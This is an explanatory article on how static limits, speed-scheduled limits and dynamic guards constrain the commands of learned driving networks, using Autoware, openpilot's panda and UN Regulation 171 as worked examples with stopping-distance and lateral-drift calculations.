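# Static limits and dynamic guards on learned driving systems in autonomous vehicles

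## How a guard sits between a learned driver and the vehicle

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle whose software steers, accelerates and brakes for some or all of a journey. Engineers long built this software as a chain of separate programs that detected objects, predicted where they would go, planned a path and followed it. Many newer systems replace much of the chain with a *learned driver*, a neural network trained on recordings of human driving or by trial and error in simulation. Some learned drivers output a *command*, the steering, throttle or brake request for a single time step. Others output a *trajectory*, a short planned path with a speed at each point.

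No one can fully specify how a large network arrives at its output, or check that output in advance for every scene the vehicle might meet. So engineers often place a much simpler mechanism between the network and the vehicle. This *guard* tests each of the network's proposals against explicit conditions, and limits, corrects or replaces any that fail. Borquez and Fisac call it a safety filter in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026), and Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, calls it a "validation layer" in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Most guards are hand-written. Waymo's is a partial exception, since the company describes it as a separate AI-based system that checks plans against physical constraints and traffic law.

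### One control cycle

The vehicle's cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) deliver readings many times a second. The learned driver uses these readings, along with the vehicle's speed and route, to produce a proposal. If the proposal is a trajectory, a conventional *controller* calculates the steering angle and acceleration needed to follow it. *Actuators*, such as the power-steering motor and the brakes, carry out the command. As the vehicle moves, the readings change and the cycle repeats.

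Autoware's *Planning component design* describes an open-source driving platform with guards at several points. Its default planner is hand-written, but a user can replace it with a learned one, the Diffusion Planner. The planning stage usually produces a 10-second trajectory with a point every 0.1 s. Autoware's *Planning Validator* checks this trajectory before it leaves the planning stage. If the trajectory fails, the validator can stop publishing, publish the last trajectory that passed, or publish the faulty one anyway, depending on a setting. With the last option, the validator acts only as an alarm. One of its plug-ins, Autoware's *Trajectory Checker*, rejects trajectories with missing or infinite numbers, points too far apart, bends too tight for the vehicle, or excessive sideways acceleration. Other plug-ins check for collisions at intersections and from behind.

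Under the default settings in Autoware's */control/command/control_cmd*, the controller then computes a new command every 0.03 s. Each command holds a target steering angle and its rate of change, plus a target speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). At this stage, Autoware's *Control Validator* compares the vehicle's heading with the trajectory's heading, using separate thresholds for warnings and errors.

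Autoware's *vehicle_cmd_gate* is the last stage before the vehicle. It selects one command from several possible sources, such as the automatic system, a remote operator or the emergency handler, and then applies a final guard. Its developers describe this guard as a way to remove abnormal values, not as a comfort filter. If it acts often, the controller upstream probably needs tuning. The vehicle's own interface also clamps any command that exceeds a physical limit and makes an emergency stop if commands arrive too rarely. Autoware also has an automatic emergency brake, which uses raw distance measurements and must work even when localisation or perception has failed.

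Steering responds to a command only after a delay, which Autoware sets to 0.24 s. The response is then gradual, with a time constant of 0.27 s, so the wheels complete about 63 per cent of the requested change 0.51 s after the command. At 30 m/s, the car travels about 15 m in that time. A guard that checks a command against the vehicle's current position is therefore using a position the vehicle will have left before the steering responds.

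### Direct commands and trajectories

The learned driver's output determines where a guard can sit and how much information it has. PilotNet (2016), an early camera-based network, mapped a front-camera image directly to a steering angle. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that such direct commands need the least engineering around the network but are hard to constrain or interpret. *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system*, a General Motors paper by Glassner, Gispan and colleagues (2019), gives the example of a command with steering 0.2 and acceleration 0.1. Whether this command is safe depends on the speed, the road, the nearby traffic and the network's next commands. A guard on direct commands sits between the network and the actuators. It can readily limit the size of a command and its change since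 the last one, but it needs its own information about the scene to do more.

Glassner and colleagues instead trained their network to output a series of positions at equal time intervals, and left the steering and pedals to a standard controller. Their design allows for a separate module that would check the trajectory for collisions, though they did not build it. They also tried an intermediate design in which the network predicted a sequence of future commands. Engineers can use a mathematical model of the car to convert these commands into a path and check it, but the check is only as accurate as the model. This version also drove worse than a network predicting one command at a time. They suggest that it lacked feedback, because its pedal and steering values were planned in advance, whereas a controller following a trajectory keeps correcting accumulated error.

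Trajectories have since become the dominant output in research, according to Guan and colleagues. Industry uses them too. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* cites EMMA, a Waymo research model that maps camera data to planned trajectories. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an onboard layer that verifies the trajectories the company's generative model produces.

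In a trajectory system, engineers can put a guard before the controller, after it, or in both places. A guard before the controller checks the trajectory, which covers several seconds of intended motion, so it can find a future collision but will miss a controller that follows a good trajectory badly. A guard after the controller checks the command, so it also covers the controller's mistakes, but only for one time step.

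*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that acts on the final throttle, brake and steering commands of TransFuser v6, a learned driver that predicts a path and a target speed. The guard also reads the network's planned path and object detections, so it can ignore a car parked at the kerb and brake for one on the path. However, if the network fails to detect a hazard, the guard may miss it too. A second channel, which treats any solid radar return on the path as an obstacle, reduces that risk but does not remove it.

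### Why a good average does not rule out rare unsafe commands

A learned driver that issues one command every 0.03 s issues 120,000 in an hour. If one in a million is unsafe, there is an unsafe command about once every eight hours of driving. If that command is wrong by 10 degrees of steering and all the others are perfect, the average error is 0.00001 degrees, too small to notice in a table of results. A single bad command might well do no harm, since the next can correct it 0.03 s later, but a network's errors tend to come in runs because the scene that produced the first bad command is still in front of the camera for the second.

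Training can make this worse. Glassner and colleagues point out that most of a motorway recording is straight driving. A network that minimises its average error can therefore score well while doing badly on curves and overtaking. Gadd, in *Understanding and controlling deviations from required behaviour*, names two related causes, scenarios missing from the training data and a shift between that data and the conditions of use. Mistakes also compound. A small mistake puts the vehicle where a human driver would rarely have been, so the network has few examples to draw on and makes a larger mistake. Guan and colleagues observe that tests comparing a network's output with a recorded human drive cannot reveal this, because the recording never shows what happens after the network's own errors.

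Patiño Idarraga and colleagues measured the gap using Fail2Drive, a simulator benchmark with 100 matched pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same hazard on the same road, but one uses familiar objects and layouts and the other unfamiliar ones. TransFuser v6 completed 93.3 per cent of the familiar routes cleanly and 70.7 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. Its combined score for progress and clean completion fell from 91.7 to 74.8. The benchmark consists of rare hazards by design, so these are not failure rates for ordinary driving, but they show that a strong score in familiar scenes can be a poor guide to performance in unfamiliar ones.

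Adding the guard raised the combined score on unfamiliar routes to 80.6 and lowered it on familiar ones to 89.4. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues attribute the lower score on familiar routes to *false interventions*, in which the guard restrains a safe command. (The opposite error, letting an unsafe command through, is a *missed intervention*.) The unguarded scores come from a public leaderboard and the guarded ones from the team's own runs, so ordinary variation between runs could account for part of the difference.

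### Stopping distance, cornering and jerk

Three pieces of physics are enough to follow how guards work. The first is stopping distance. A vehicle at speed *v* that brakes at a constant rate *b* takes a time *v*/*b* to stop, and its average speed on the way is *v*/2, so it covers

*d* = *v*²/(2*b*).

A car braking at 6 m/s² from a speed of *v* m/s needs *v*²/12 metres to stop, which is 18.75 m at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and 75 m at 30 m/s (108 km/h). Doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance. Any delay before the brakes act adds *v* times the delay, or 3 m for every tenth of a second at 30 m/s.

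In a steady turn, a car's sideways or *lateral acceleration* increases with the square of its speed. It equals *v*²κ, where *v* is the speed and the curvature κ is one divided by the radius of the turn. On a bend of 100 m radius, a car at 15 m/s has a lateral acceleration of 2.25 m/s². At 30 m/s it is 9 m/s², close to the most that ordinary tyres can sustain on dry asphalt.

*Jerk* is the rate at which acceleration changes. A car that goes from no braking to braking at 6 m/s² in half a second has a jerk of 12 m/s³ in magnitude. Limiting jerk smooths the ride and removes sudden jumps in the command, but it also lengthens stops. With that half-second build-up, the stop from 30 m/s takes about 82.4 m instead of 75 m. Autoware's developers warn that too tight a limit also makes some vehicles start slowly and roll back on hills.

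### Static limits, scheduled limits and dynamic guards

A *static limit* is a fixed bound on a command, which engineers set before driving. Autoware's command gate, for example, has one for the highest speed a command may request in autonomous mode. The driver-assistance software openpilot also relies on fixed limits. Such limits are simple to test, but one value has to suit every situation. A fixed steering limit that kept lateral acceleration below 3 m/s² at 30 m/s would forbid any turn tighter than a 300 m radius, so the car could never turn at a city junction.

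A *scheduled limit* is set by a fixed table or formula according to the vehicle's own state or operating conditions. The gate in Autoware stores limits on steering, acceleration and jerk at a series of reference speeds and interpolates between them. If a table allowed 0.5 radians of steering at 5 m/s and 0.1 at 25 m/s (invented figures), the limit at 15 m/s would be 0.3. The vehicle's surroundings don't affect this limit, which is the same on an empty road as behind a lorry.

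A *dynamic guard* recomputes its check at each time step from the motion of the vehicle and its surroundings. For example, Patiño Idarraga and colleagues use one to stop their vehicle at red lights. It calculates the highest speed from which the car can still stop in the remaining distance, √(2*bd*), where *b* is the braking deceleration and *d* is the distance, and brakes if the car is going faster. With 40 m left and 6 m/s² of braking, that speed is about 21.9 m/s, and one metre later it falls to 21.6 m/s.

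Authors do not use these names consistently. In Autoware, "static" and "dynamic" obstacle avoidance refer to whether the obstacle moves, not to how a limit behaves. The gate's developers call its limits "absolute", but most of them vary with speed and so are scheduled limits here. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues group all five of their rules under one scene-dependent guard, but their steering limit depends only on speed. The safest way to classify a guard is by which measurements can change its threshold while the vehicle is moving.

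### Driver assistance and driverless operation

Engineers usually describe automation by numbered levels. At Level 2, driver assistance, the system steers and controls speed while a person watches the road and is ready to take over at any moment. At Level 4, the vehicle drives itself without supervision within its *operational design domain* (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for.

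In driver assistance, a guard can provide much of its protection by keeping a bad command mild enough for the driver to correct. For example, if a car 1.8 m wide is in the middle of a straight lane 3.5 m wide, a false steering command that produces 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration puts its side over the line in about 0.75 s. At 1 m/s² it takes 1.3 s, which gives an attentive driver a better chance to correct it, though hardly a comfortable one.

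A driverless vehicle has no person to take over when the guard rejects a command, so it needs a *fallback*, a simpler manoeuvre or planner that controls the vehicle instead. In one simulated case in Patiño Idarraga and colleagues, the learned driver planned a route into the oncoming lane. The guard had no better route available, so it stopped the car, which stayed there until the test timed out. Stopping is better than a collision, but a stationary car in live traffic is also a hazard.

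Waymo calls the gradual improvement of a driver-assistance system into full autonomy "a false summit", partly because human supervisors may unconsciously smooth over situations that would expose the system's faults. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it still seems right that the safety record of a supervised system measures the software and the person together.

### Three levels at which to claim safety

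The narrowest kind of claim about a guard concerns only the commands that reach the actuators, for example that no steering request ever exceeds a given rate. The claim holds only if the guard is correct, its hardware works, and no command can bypass it. Engineers can test such a claim thoroughly, and sometimes prove it, because it doesn't depend on traffic or tyre behaviour. It doesn't establish that the car will avoid a collision, since a command within the limit can still steer the car into a wall.

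A claim about the vehicle's state, such as that the car stays in its lane or can always stop before the obstacle ahead, is stronger and depends on physical assumptions. If a wet road cuts the available braking from 6 to 3 m/s², stopping from 30 m/s takes 150 m, and a guard that still assumes 75 m will brake too late even if it follows all its rules. RoboticLab's *V&V of Planning, Decision-Making, and Control* points out that a vehicle can also be unsafe when the planner produces a correct trajectory and the controller follows it accurately, because perception was late or the vehicle's estimate of its position had drifted. Borquez and Fisac therefore limit certified safety to the filter's operational design domain, where its assumptions hold.

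The public mostly cares about the third level, the outcome in traffic. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, reports that the company's vehicles had between 82 and 92 per cent fewer crashes than average human drivers in three categories (airbag deployments, injuries, and serious injuries or worse) over more than 170 million miles without a human driver, to December 2025. These are Waymo's own figures, and they describe the whole system in the cities where it operates, so they do not isolate the validation layer's contribution. Measuring a guard's contribution requires testing the same learned driver with and without it, as Patiño Idarraga and colleagues did. With the guard, pedestrian collisions fell from 6.3 to 3.0 per cent of routes, but infractions for driving too slowly rose from 72.3 to 92.0 per cent. On a real road, some of that lost speed could cause crashes. Guan and colleagues warn that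 an emergency brake that triggers too often risks rear-end collisions, even when each braking command is within its limit.

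## Fixed limits on steering, acceleration and braking

The hard part of setting a static limit is choosing its value. Engineers usually assume the software sends the worst command it can, calculate how far the car would move before the driver takes over, and lower the largest permitted command until that movement is tolerable. They don't need to know why the software would fail, so this method is well suited to neural networks.

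The best public example is openpilot, driver-assistance software from the company comma, because anyone can read its guard's source code and tests. An owner fits a small computer with cameras to a compatible car. A neural network on this device computes where the car should go, and the device sends steering and speed requests over the car's *CAN bus*, the shared wiring that carries short messages between its electronic units. Before reaching the bus, the requests pass through the guard, which runs on a separate microcontroller that comma calls the panda.

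### From a hazard to a number

comma's documentation page *Safety* sets two main requirements. The driver must be able to retake control immediately by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely. Neither can be tested until someone attaches distances, times and forces to it. In 2018 comma did so for developers who were adding new makes of car:

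- Acceleration must stay between 2 m/s² and −3.5 m/s², where the negative figure is braking.
- After a completely wrong steering command, the driver must have at least 1 s before the car significantly leaves its path.
- The driver must have the same 1 s if steering torque suddenly disappears in a bend.
- The driver must be able to overrule the steering with less than 3 Nm of extra torque at the wheel.
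- After the driver presses either pedal or the cancel button, the guard must refuse every non-zero steering, throttle and brake command until the driver engages the system again.

On an ordinary steering wheel, 3 Nm is a pull of about 16 N at the rim, roughly the weight of a 1.6 kg bag. Power steering needs a limit like this because its motor can be stronger than the driver. The motor produces around one horsepower, according to comma, which warns that badly written software could make a car impossible to steer by hand.

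If the software wrongly accelerates at the 2 m/s² limit for one second, the car gains 2 m/s and ends up 1 m ahead of where it should be. A second of wrong braking at the 3.5 m/s² limit slows the car by 3.5 m/s and leaves it 1.75 m behind. Most following distances leave room for errors of that size. There is much less room to the side, so the steering limits matter more.

### Which values the code uses

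comma's code from 2024 mostly keeps the 2018 acceleration limits, with some differences between makes. For Ford cars the guard's tests use 2 and −3.5 m/s². For Toyotas the guard allows 2 m/s², but openpilot's own controller stops at 1.5 for smoother tuning. The setting for General Motors cars is −4 m/s², because the controller may need extra braking on a downhill slope. There comma relies on the controller to keep the average over two seconds within −3.5 m/s², a figure it takes from ISO 15622, the international standard for adaptive cruise control.

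The steering requirement has become more exact. *Safety* now cites ISO 15622 and ISO 11270, the standard for lane-keeping assistance, and states that their sideways limits amount to 0.9 s of maximum actuation for a deviation of 1 m. The 2018 version allowed one second and did not define "significantly", though it gave crossing a lane line as an example.

The pedal rule has loosened slightly. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a comma blog post, states that pressing the brake must always cancel control. Pressing the accelerator also cancels it in the standard software, but a setting lets the driver accelerate without disengaging the system, as General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot do. *Source code for panda.tests.safety.hyundai_common*, comma's automated tests for Hyundai cars, checks that a simulated press of the cancel button immediately withdraws permission to send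 control commands.

### Three checks on one steering message

On General Motors cars, openpilot steers by requesting a torque about 33 times a second. In 2024, comma's settings for these cars combined three simple checks.

The *absolute cap* limits steering torque to 3 Nm in either direction, however badly the network misreads the road. With only this cap, the torque could still jump from zero to 3 Nm in a single message, and the driver would feel the wheel jerk.

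A *rate limit* bounds how much each command can differ from the last. Torque may grow by 0.1 Nm per message, so going from zero to the full 3 Nm takes 30 messages, or about 0.9 s (a different quantity from the 0.9 s in the steering requirement). The controller releases torque faster, at 0.15 Nm per message, so going from full torque to zero takes about 0.6 s. The rate limit greatly reduces the effect of a brief error. If the network commands full left steering in three consecutive messages and then recovers, the car receives at most 0.3 Nm. A persistent error still reaches the torque cap, so the guard needs both the cap and the rate limit.

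The third check compares the command with the torque the driver is applying. Resistance of up to 0.65 Nm changes nothing, since a hand resting on the wheel can produce that much. Beyond that, each further 1 Nm of resistance lowers the permitted torque by 4 Nm. A driver who pulls against the system with 1 Nm reduces the permitted torque to 1.6 Nm, and one who pulls with 1.4 Nm, less than half of the 3 Nm in the override requirement, reduces it to zero. If this check failed, the absolute cap would still limit the motor to about the torque that the driver is supposed to be able to overcome.

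Toyotas use a variant that caps the torque command at 1,500, in the steering unit's own units, and keeps it within 350 of the torque the motor is actually delivering. Without the second limit, if a fault stopped the motor from producing torque, the command could climb to 1,500 and the car would lurch when the motor started working again.

### The guard blocks messages and does not trim them

A guard can *clip* an excessive command, for example by reducing a 5 Nm command to 3 Nm, or *block* it and send nothing. Autoware's gate clips excessive commands, while openpilot's panda blocks them.

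comma's *opendbc*, the code library that now contains the guard, describes a permission flag called controls_allowed which "allows or blocks a subset of messages". The tests treat the numerical limits in the same way. For Ford cars, which take a requested path curvature instead of a torque, a test sends the guard a curvature exactly on the rate limit and then one slightly beyond it. The first message must go through and the second must not. No test expects an altered message to come out.

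openpilot's controller clips its own requests to stay within the limits before it sends them, and comma sets some of the guard's limits a little looser than the controller's to avoid false interventions. The guard should therefore have nothing to block in normal driving. A message that breaks a limit is a sign that the controller's own limiter has failed, so there is a good case for blocking the whole message rather than clipping it. But blocking also removes steering assistance, perhaps in the middle of a bend, so it is the better choice only if the driver is ready to steer.

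The tests also show that much of a guard's work is blocking indirect ways to control the car. In a Ford steering message, the curvature, its rate of change, a sideways offset and an angle can all influence the path. The guard limits the curvature and blocks any message in which one of the other three is not zero. Otherwise a faulty program could keep the curvature at a harmless value and steer the car with the offset. On Hyundais, openpilot can send simulated presses of the cruise-control buttons. According to *Source code for panda.tests.safety.hyundai_common*, the guard passes a simulated "cancel" whenever cruise control is on, passes "resume" only while control is already permitted, and never passes "set". On cars where openpilot leaves speed control to the manufacturer's system, the guard also requires that someone has recently pressed a button before it permits control, so the learned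 driver can't switch itself on.

### What a torque limit does to the car

The requirement concerns the car's path, but on most cars the guard limits steering torque. The sideways acceleration that a given torque produces depends on the model of car, its speed and the sideways slope of the road, among other things. A slope of 6 per cent alone adds or removes about 0.6 m/s² through gravity. *commaSteeringControl* (2023), a dataset from about 12,500 hours of driving with openpilot engaged, exists because this relationship is hard to calculate. Since a cap on torque does not set a fixed cap on acceleration, engineers have to test what the worst permitted torque does to each model, and comma does this by *injection testing*, in which it deliberately sends extreme commands to a car.

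Torque has one real advantage as the quantity to limit. In a turn, the front tyres push the steering back towards the centre, and they push harder as the sideways force grows. The same torque therefore turns the wheels less at high speed. Torque Interceptor 2's *Torque Limits*, the documentation of a hobbyist steering project, relies on this when it argues that its limits need not take speed into account. That may be reasonable for small torques, but it doesn't hold for every quantity a guard might limit. Ford's fixed cap on curvature, for example, is 0.02 per metre, a turn of 50 m radius. At 10 m/s this gives a lateral acceleration of 2 m/s². At 30 m/s it would give 18 m/s², about twice what ordinary tyres can manage, so on a motorway the cap protects nobody and other checks have to do the work. (Ford's rate limit varies with speed, a kind of limit that the next section covers.)

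Carmakers' steering units also limit the torque they deliver in response to messages from lane-keeping systems, usually according to speed. openpilot uses these same messages and adds the panda's limits, so the steering unit would still restrict the command if the panda failed. On some Toyotas, comma has measured how fast the unit itself lets torque change, and the limit is about 1,500 torque units per second.

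Some hobbyists have bypassed the steering unit's built-in torque limit. Many cars can park themselves, so their steering units allow very high torque at walking pace. If software falsely reports a speed of 5 mph, the unit will apply that torque even at motorway speed. Staff at comma tried this in a Prius on a closed airstrip and thought the car was going to roll over. They concluded that no outside guard could make the method safe. Such a guard would have to rely on the steering-angle reading on the CAN bus, and carmakers didn't design that sensor for safety-critical use. An outside guard therefore works well partly because the car already has competent limits of its own.

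### What the United Nations regulation requires

Carmakers who want approval for driver assistance in Europe and many other countries face a separate set of limits. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from UNECE, the United Nations body that writes vehicle rules, covers Level 2 systems and came into force in September 2024.

In its original version, the regulation requires the manufacturer to declare the lateral acceleration up to which the system will keep the vehicle from unintentionally crossing a lane marking. The declared value may not exceed 3 m/s² for cars and light vans, or 2.5 m/s² for buses and heavier goods vehicles. Lateral jerk, as a moving average over half a second, may not exceed 5 m/s³. *Lateral Jerk (LatJ)*, an entry in the Criticality Metrics catalogue of danger measures, lists a target of 0.5 g per second (4.9 m/s³) from the older UN Regulation 79, so the jerk figure has hardly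 changed.

The 3 m/s² figure limits the lateral acceleration that the manufacturer may claim the system can handle in a bend. It does not strictly cap faulty commands, which fall under a separate requirement called *controllability*. Every control action, including one caused by a failure, must remain manageable for a driver with a realistic reaction time. The regulation lists limits on steering output as one way to achieve this, along with driver monitoring and the car's position in its lane. It leaves the numbers to the manufacturer, who must justify them to the approval authority.

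UNECE sets no numerical limit on braking or acceleration, but requires both to stay manageable for the driver and surrounding traffic unless safety requires harder braking. openpilot's fixed braking limit of 3.5 m/s² has no such exception, so it keeps wrong commands mild but also blocks some correct ones. From 30 m/s, a car braking at that limit needs about 129 m to stop, compared with 75 m at 6 m/s². UNECE defines a risk of imminent collision as one that braking below 5 m/s² can't avoid. By that definition, openpilot can't avoid any imminent collision by braking, even if its network detects the danger perfectly.

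Emergency braking therefore has to come from other systems. The regulation requires every approved vehicle to have a separate automatic emergency brake and forbids the assistance system from switching it off while active. Similarly, comma's guard for Ford cars blocks any message commanding the car to refuse emergency braking.

### How long one metre of drift takes

The sideways limits can be turned back into a time for the driver. Take a car going straight in its lane when the steering fails in the worst permitted way. If lateral acceleration is *a* from the first instant, the sideways distance after time *t* is

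*y* = ½*at*²,

so at 3 m/s² the car has moved 1 m after √(2/3) s, or about 0.82 s.

A real car's lateral acceleration takes time to build up. If it grows at 5 m/s³, it reaches 3 m/s² after 0.6 s. By then the car has moved 0.18 m sideways and has a sideways speed of 0.9 m/s. If the acceleration then stays at 3 m/s², the remaining 0.82 m of a 1 m shift takes another 0.5 s, for a total of about 1.1 s.

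comma's 0.9 s falls between these two results. Acceleration of a constant 2.5 m/s² would produce it. So, nearly, would the worst case that the averaging in the UN regulation permits. An average jerk of 5 m/s³ over half a second means that lateral acceleration can change by at most 2.5 m/s² in any half-second, but all of that change may come at once. A fault that jumps straight to 2.5 m/s², and then to 3 m/s² half a second later, moves the car 1 m in about 0.88 s. comma publishes no calculation, so this match is suggestive and no more.

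| Time after the fault | Sideways drift at 3 m/s² from the start | Drift if acceleration builds at 5 m/s³ up to 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.4 m | 0.1 m |
| 1.0 s | 1.5 m | 0.8 m |
| 1.5 s | 3.4 m | 2.2 m |
| 2.0 s | 6.0 m | 4.4 m |

The jerk limit roughly halves the drift in the first second, but the percentage reduction shrinks after that. It helps a driver who responds quickly much more than one who is looking at a phone.

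The time a car takes to drift one metre also overstates how long the driver has to react. By then, the car is moving sideways at about 2.4 m/s. Even if the driver instantly applied 3 m/s² in the other direction, the car would drift about another metre before the sideways motion ended. The car in the previous section has 0.85 m between its side and the lane line. To keep it inside the line with a correction of that strength, the driver would have to act within about 0.5 s of a sudden fault, or 0.8 s of one that builds at 5 m/s³. A driver can steer harder than 3 m/s², which allows some more time, but reacting within the 0.9 s given for a 1 m drift still does not guarantee that the car stays in the lane.

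The acceleration cap protects less on a bend. Suppose the car is correctly turning left at 2 m/s² when a fault causes a command of 3 m/s² to the right. The car then accelerates sideways at 5 m/s² relative to the lane, and with the cap alone it would be 1 m off course in 0.63 s. A jerk limit of 5 m/s³ extends this to about 1.06 s, almost the same as on a straight road, because the change in acceleration takes a full second.

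### Does safety depend on the neural network?

comma draws a bold conclusion from this design. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* claims that "none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network", or on anything else that runs on the main device. Users may therefore change the network, the tuning or the sensors as they like, provided that they leave the panda's code and the driver monitoring alone. comma's rules for modified versions are stricter about the guard itself. Under *Safety*, anyone who changes its code loses the right to use the openpilot trademark and must keep the full set of safety tests passing, and comma bans those who don't comply from its servers.

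This claim is correct as far as commands are concerned. If a random number generator replaced the neural network, the steering torque on a General Motors car would still stay within 3 Nm, rise by no more than 0.1 Nm per message and yield to the driver's steering. The claim doesn't depend on the network, only on the panda working and having limits that suit the car.

The claim that fixed limits keep people from being hurt also depends on two premises that comma states. The driver must always be paying attention, and in this kind of system "doing nothing is always a safe option".

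The first premise is fragile. openpilot monitors the driver with a camera, but the monitoring program runs outside the panda, and a camera system that judges where someone is looking is usually a learned system itself. Ensuring attention therefore depends on some of the software that the claim sets aside. UNECE notes that current systems detect physical signs of disengagement but can't directly assess whether a driver is mentally engaged. It also warns that the better a system is, the more its driver will trust it and the less closely they will supervise it. Improving the network could therefore weaken the premise behind the guard's limits.

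The network's quality also matters because drivers don't catch every error. Suppose a driver misses one dangerous error in 1,000 (an invented figure). If the network makes such an error every 100 hours, one gets past the driver about once in 100,000 hours. If a user swaps in a network that makes one every hour, one gets past the driver about once in 1,000 hours, a hundred times as often, even though the guard's limits are the same.

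Sending no commands is often safe in driver assistance, because the driver is supposed to be ready to take over, but there are exceptions. A car at 30 m/s on a bend of 300 m radius needs 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration to stay in its lane. If the assistance cuts out and the wheels return to the centre, the car leaves the curve as quickly as it would leave a straight road under the worst permitted command, and can be 1 m off course in 0.82 s. A rate limit in the guard cannot slow this departure, because the assistance has stopped sending commands. comma evidently knew about the problem in 2018, when it asked for one second of reaction time after a loss of torque. To stay within 1 m of its course for that second, the car would have to be cornering at no more than 2 m/s² when the torque was lost.

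UNECE is more cautious and treats a sudden stop in assistance as a hazard in itself. When a failure occurs, the system must reduce its assistance gradually if that is safe. If a front tyre begins to cross a lane marking because the system has reached its limits, the system must keep assisting as far as it can and warn the driver.

comma's defence is that its competitors are in the same position. In 2018 it pointed out that no driver-assistance system on the market guaranteed its perception or planning, and that the driver was there to make up the difference. That is a fair reply to anyone who singles out openpilot. It also concedes that the limits are only half of the safety argument, and it offers nothing to a driverless car.

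### A collision inside every limit

Two cars travel side by side on a motorway at 30 m/s. Each is 1.8 m wide and in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, which leaves 1.7 m between them. The learned driving system in the left-hand car misclassifies worn paint as a bend and steers gently to the right. The car's lateral acceleration builds at 5 m/s³ to 1 m/s², a third of the limit in the UN regulation, and stays there. The steering torque is small and rises slowly. If the human driver doesn't react, the cars touch after about 1.9 s.

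No fixed limit on these quantities can prevent this without causing harm elsewhere. At 30 m/s, a lateral acceleration of 1 m/s² corresponds to a curve of 900 m radius, an ordinary motorway bend. The same command would be correct there, and a guard that blocked it would send the car straight on towards the next lane or the barrier. The correct command and the dangerous one can have the same torque, rate of change and speed. Telling them apart requires the positions of the lane and the other car, which the guard's checks do not use.

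A car that approaches a stationary lorry at 30 m/s with an acceleration command of zero stays within any limits on acceleration, braking and jerk until it hits the lorry.

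## Limits that change with speed, grip and operating conditions

Static limits use no information about the car's situation. Speed is the easiest information to add, since every car already measures it. The appropriate steering limit differs about ninefold between city and motorway speeds.

### Why one steering cap cannot serve every speed

Engineers can calculate a speed-dependent steering limit from the *kinematic bicycle model*, which treats a car as a two-wheeler. The model merges the front wheels into one wheel that steers and the rear wheels into one that doesn't, and it assumes that each wheel travels exactly where it points. If the front wheel turns by an angle δ, lines drawn along the two axles meet at the centre of the turn. With the wheelbase *L* (the distance between the axles), those lines form a right-angled triangle in which

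tan δ = *L*/*R*,

where *R* is the radius of the rear wheel's path. TIER IV, a company that develops Autoware, gives an equivalent equation for Autoware's planning simulator, in which the car's heading changes at a rate of (*v*/*L*) tan δ. Lateral acceleration is *v*²/*R*, so a limit of *a* on lateral acceleration becomes a limit on the steering angle:

δ = arctan(*La*/*v*²).

The figures below are for a wheelbase of 2.7 m and the 3 m/s² ceiling from the previous section.

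| Speed | Tightest radius | Largest road-wheel angle | Lateral acceleration at a fixed 4.6° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 8 m | 18.0° | 0.75 m/s² |
| 10 m/s | 33 m | 4.6° | 3 m/s² |
| 20 m/s | 133 m | 1.2° | 12 m/s² |
| 30 m/s | 300 m | 0.5° | 27 m/s² |

A fixed steering-angle cap of 4.6° suits 10 m/s, but at 30 m/s it would permit about three times the lateral acceleration that ordinary tyres can supply. A cap of 0.5° would rule out turning at junctions. The limit on how fast the steering may move also falls as the car's speed rises. Keeping lateral jerk below 5 m/s³ allows the road wheels to turn at up to 7.7 degrees per second at 10 m/s, but only 0.9 at 30 m/s.

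Tyres slip sideways slightly in a turn, so a typical car needs roughly 0.3° of extra steering for each 1 m/s² of lateral acceleration. At 30 m/s, a car held to 0.5° of steering would reach only about 1.1 m/s² of lateral acceleration. This adds a safety margin if the steering command is faulty, but if the road does bend at a 300 m radius, the car needs about 1.4° and the guard will make it run wide.

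### The limits in Autoware's command gate

The main speed-dependent limits in the command gate of Autoware are:

| Parameter | What it limits |
|---|---|
| lon_acc_lim_for_lon_vel | forward acceleration and braking |
| lon_jerk_lim_for_lon_acc | jerk from speeding up or slowing down |
| lat_acc_lim_for_steer_cmd | lateral acceleration from the steering command |
| lat_jerk_lim_for_steer_cmd | lateral jerk from the steering command |
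| steer_cmd_lim | steering angle |
| steer_rate_lim_for_steer_cmd | how fast the steering angle may change |
| steer_cmd_diff_lim_from_current_steer | gap between the commanded and the actual steering angle |

The right limits depend on the vehicle, and the documentation gives no recommended values. The gate uses one full set of limits, "nominal", in normal autonomous driving and another, "on_transition", while control passes to the automatic system, when the new command may differ sharply from what the driver was doing.

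The gate interpolates linearly between reference speeds, which can permit too much steering. As speed rises, the correct steering limit falls steeply at first and then flattens, so a straight line between two correct points lies above it. If an engineer enters only 4.6° at 10 m/s and 0.5° at 30 m/s, the gate would permit about 2.6° at 20 m/s. On the bicycle model, that angle produces 6.6 m/s² of lateral acceleration, more than twice the intended 3 m/s². Adding a point at 20 m/s cuts the worst excess considerably, and the separate limit on lateral acceleration should catch the remaining excess.

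None of the gate's listed inputs describes grip or weather. Autoware's *Control component design* assumes that the vehicle has anti-lock brakes (ABS), which stop the wheels locking, and electronic stability control (ESC), which brakes individual wheels to stop a spin. It relies on those systems to respond if the car starts to rotate because the tyres on one side have slipped.

A steering limit also works only if the car reaches the bend slowly enough. Autoware's *Velocity Smoother*, part of the planning software, lowers the planned speed in curves to keep the steering rate within its own speed-dependent limits. However, it skips any speed reduction that would need more than the nominal jerk, so if a sharp curve appears in the plan just ahead of the car, it does not lower the speed at all. The gate may then have to clip the steering while the car is going too fast for the curve.

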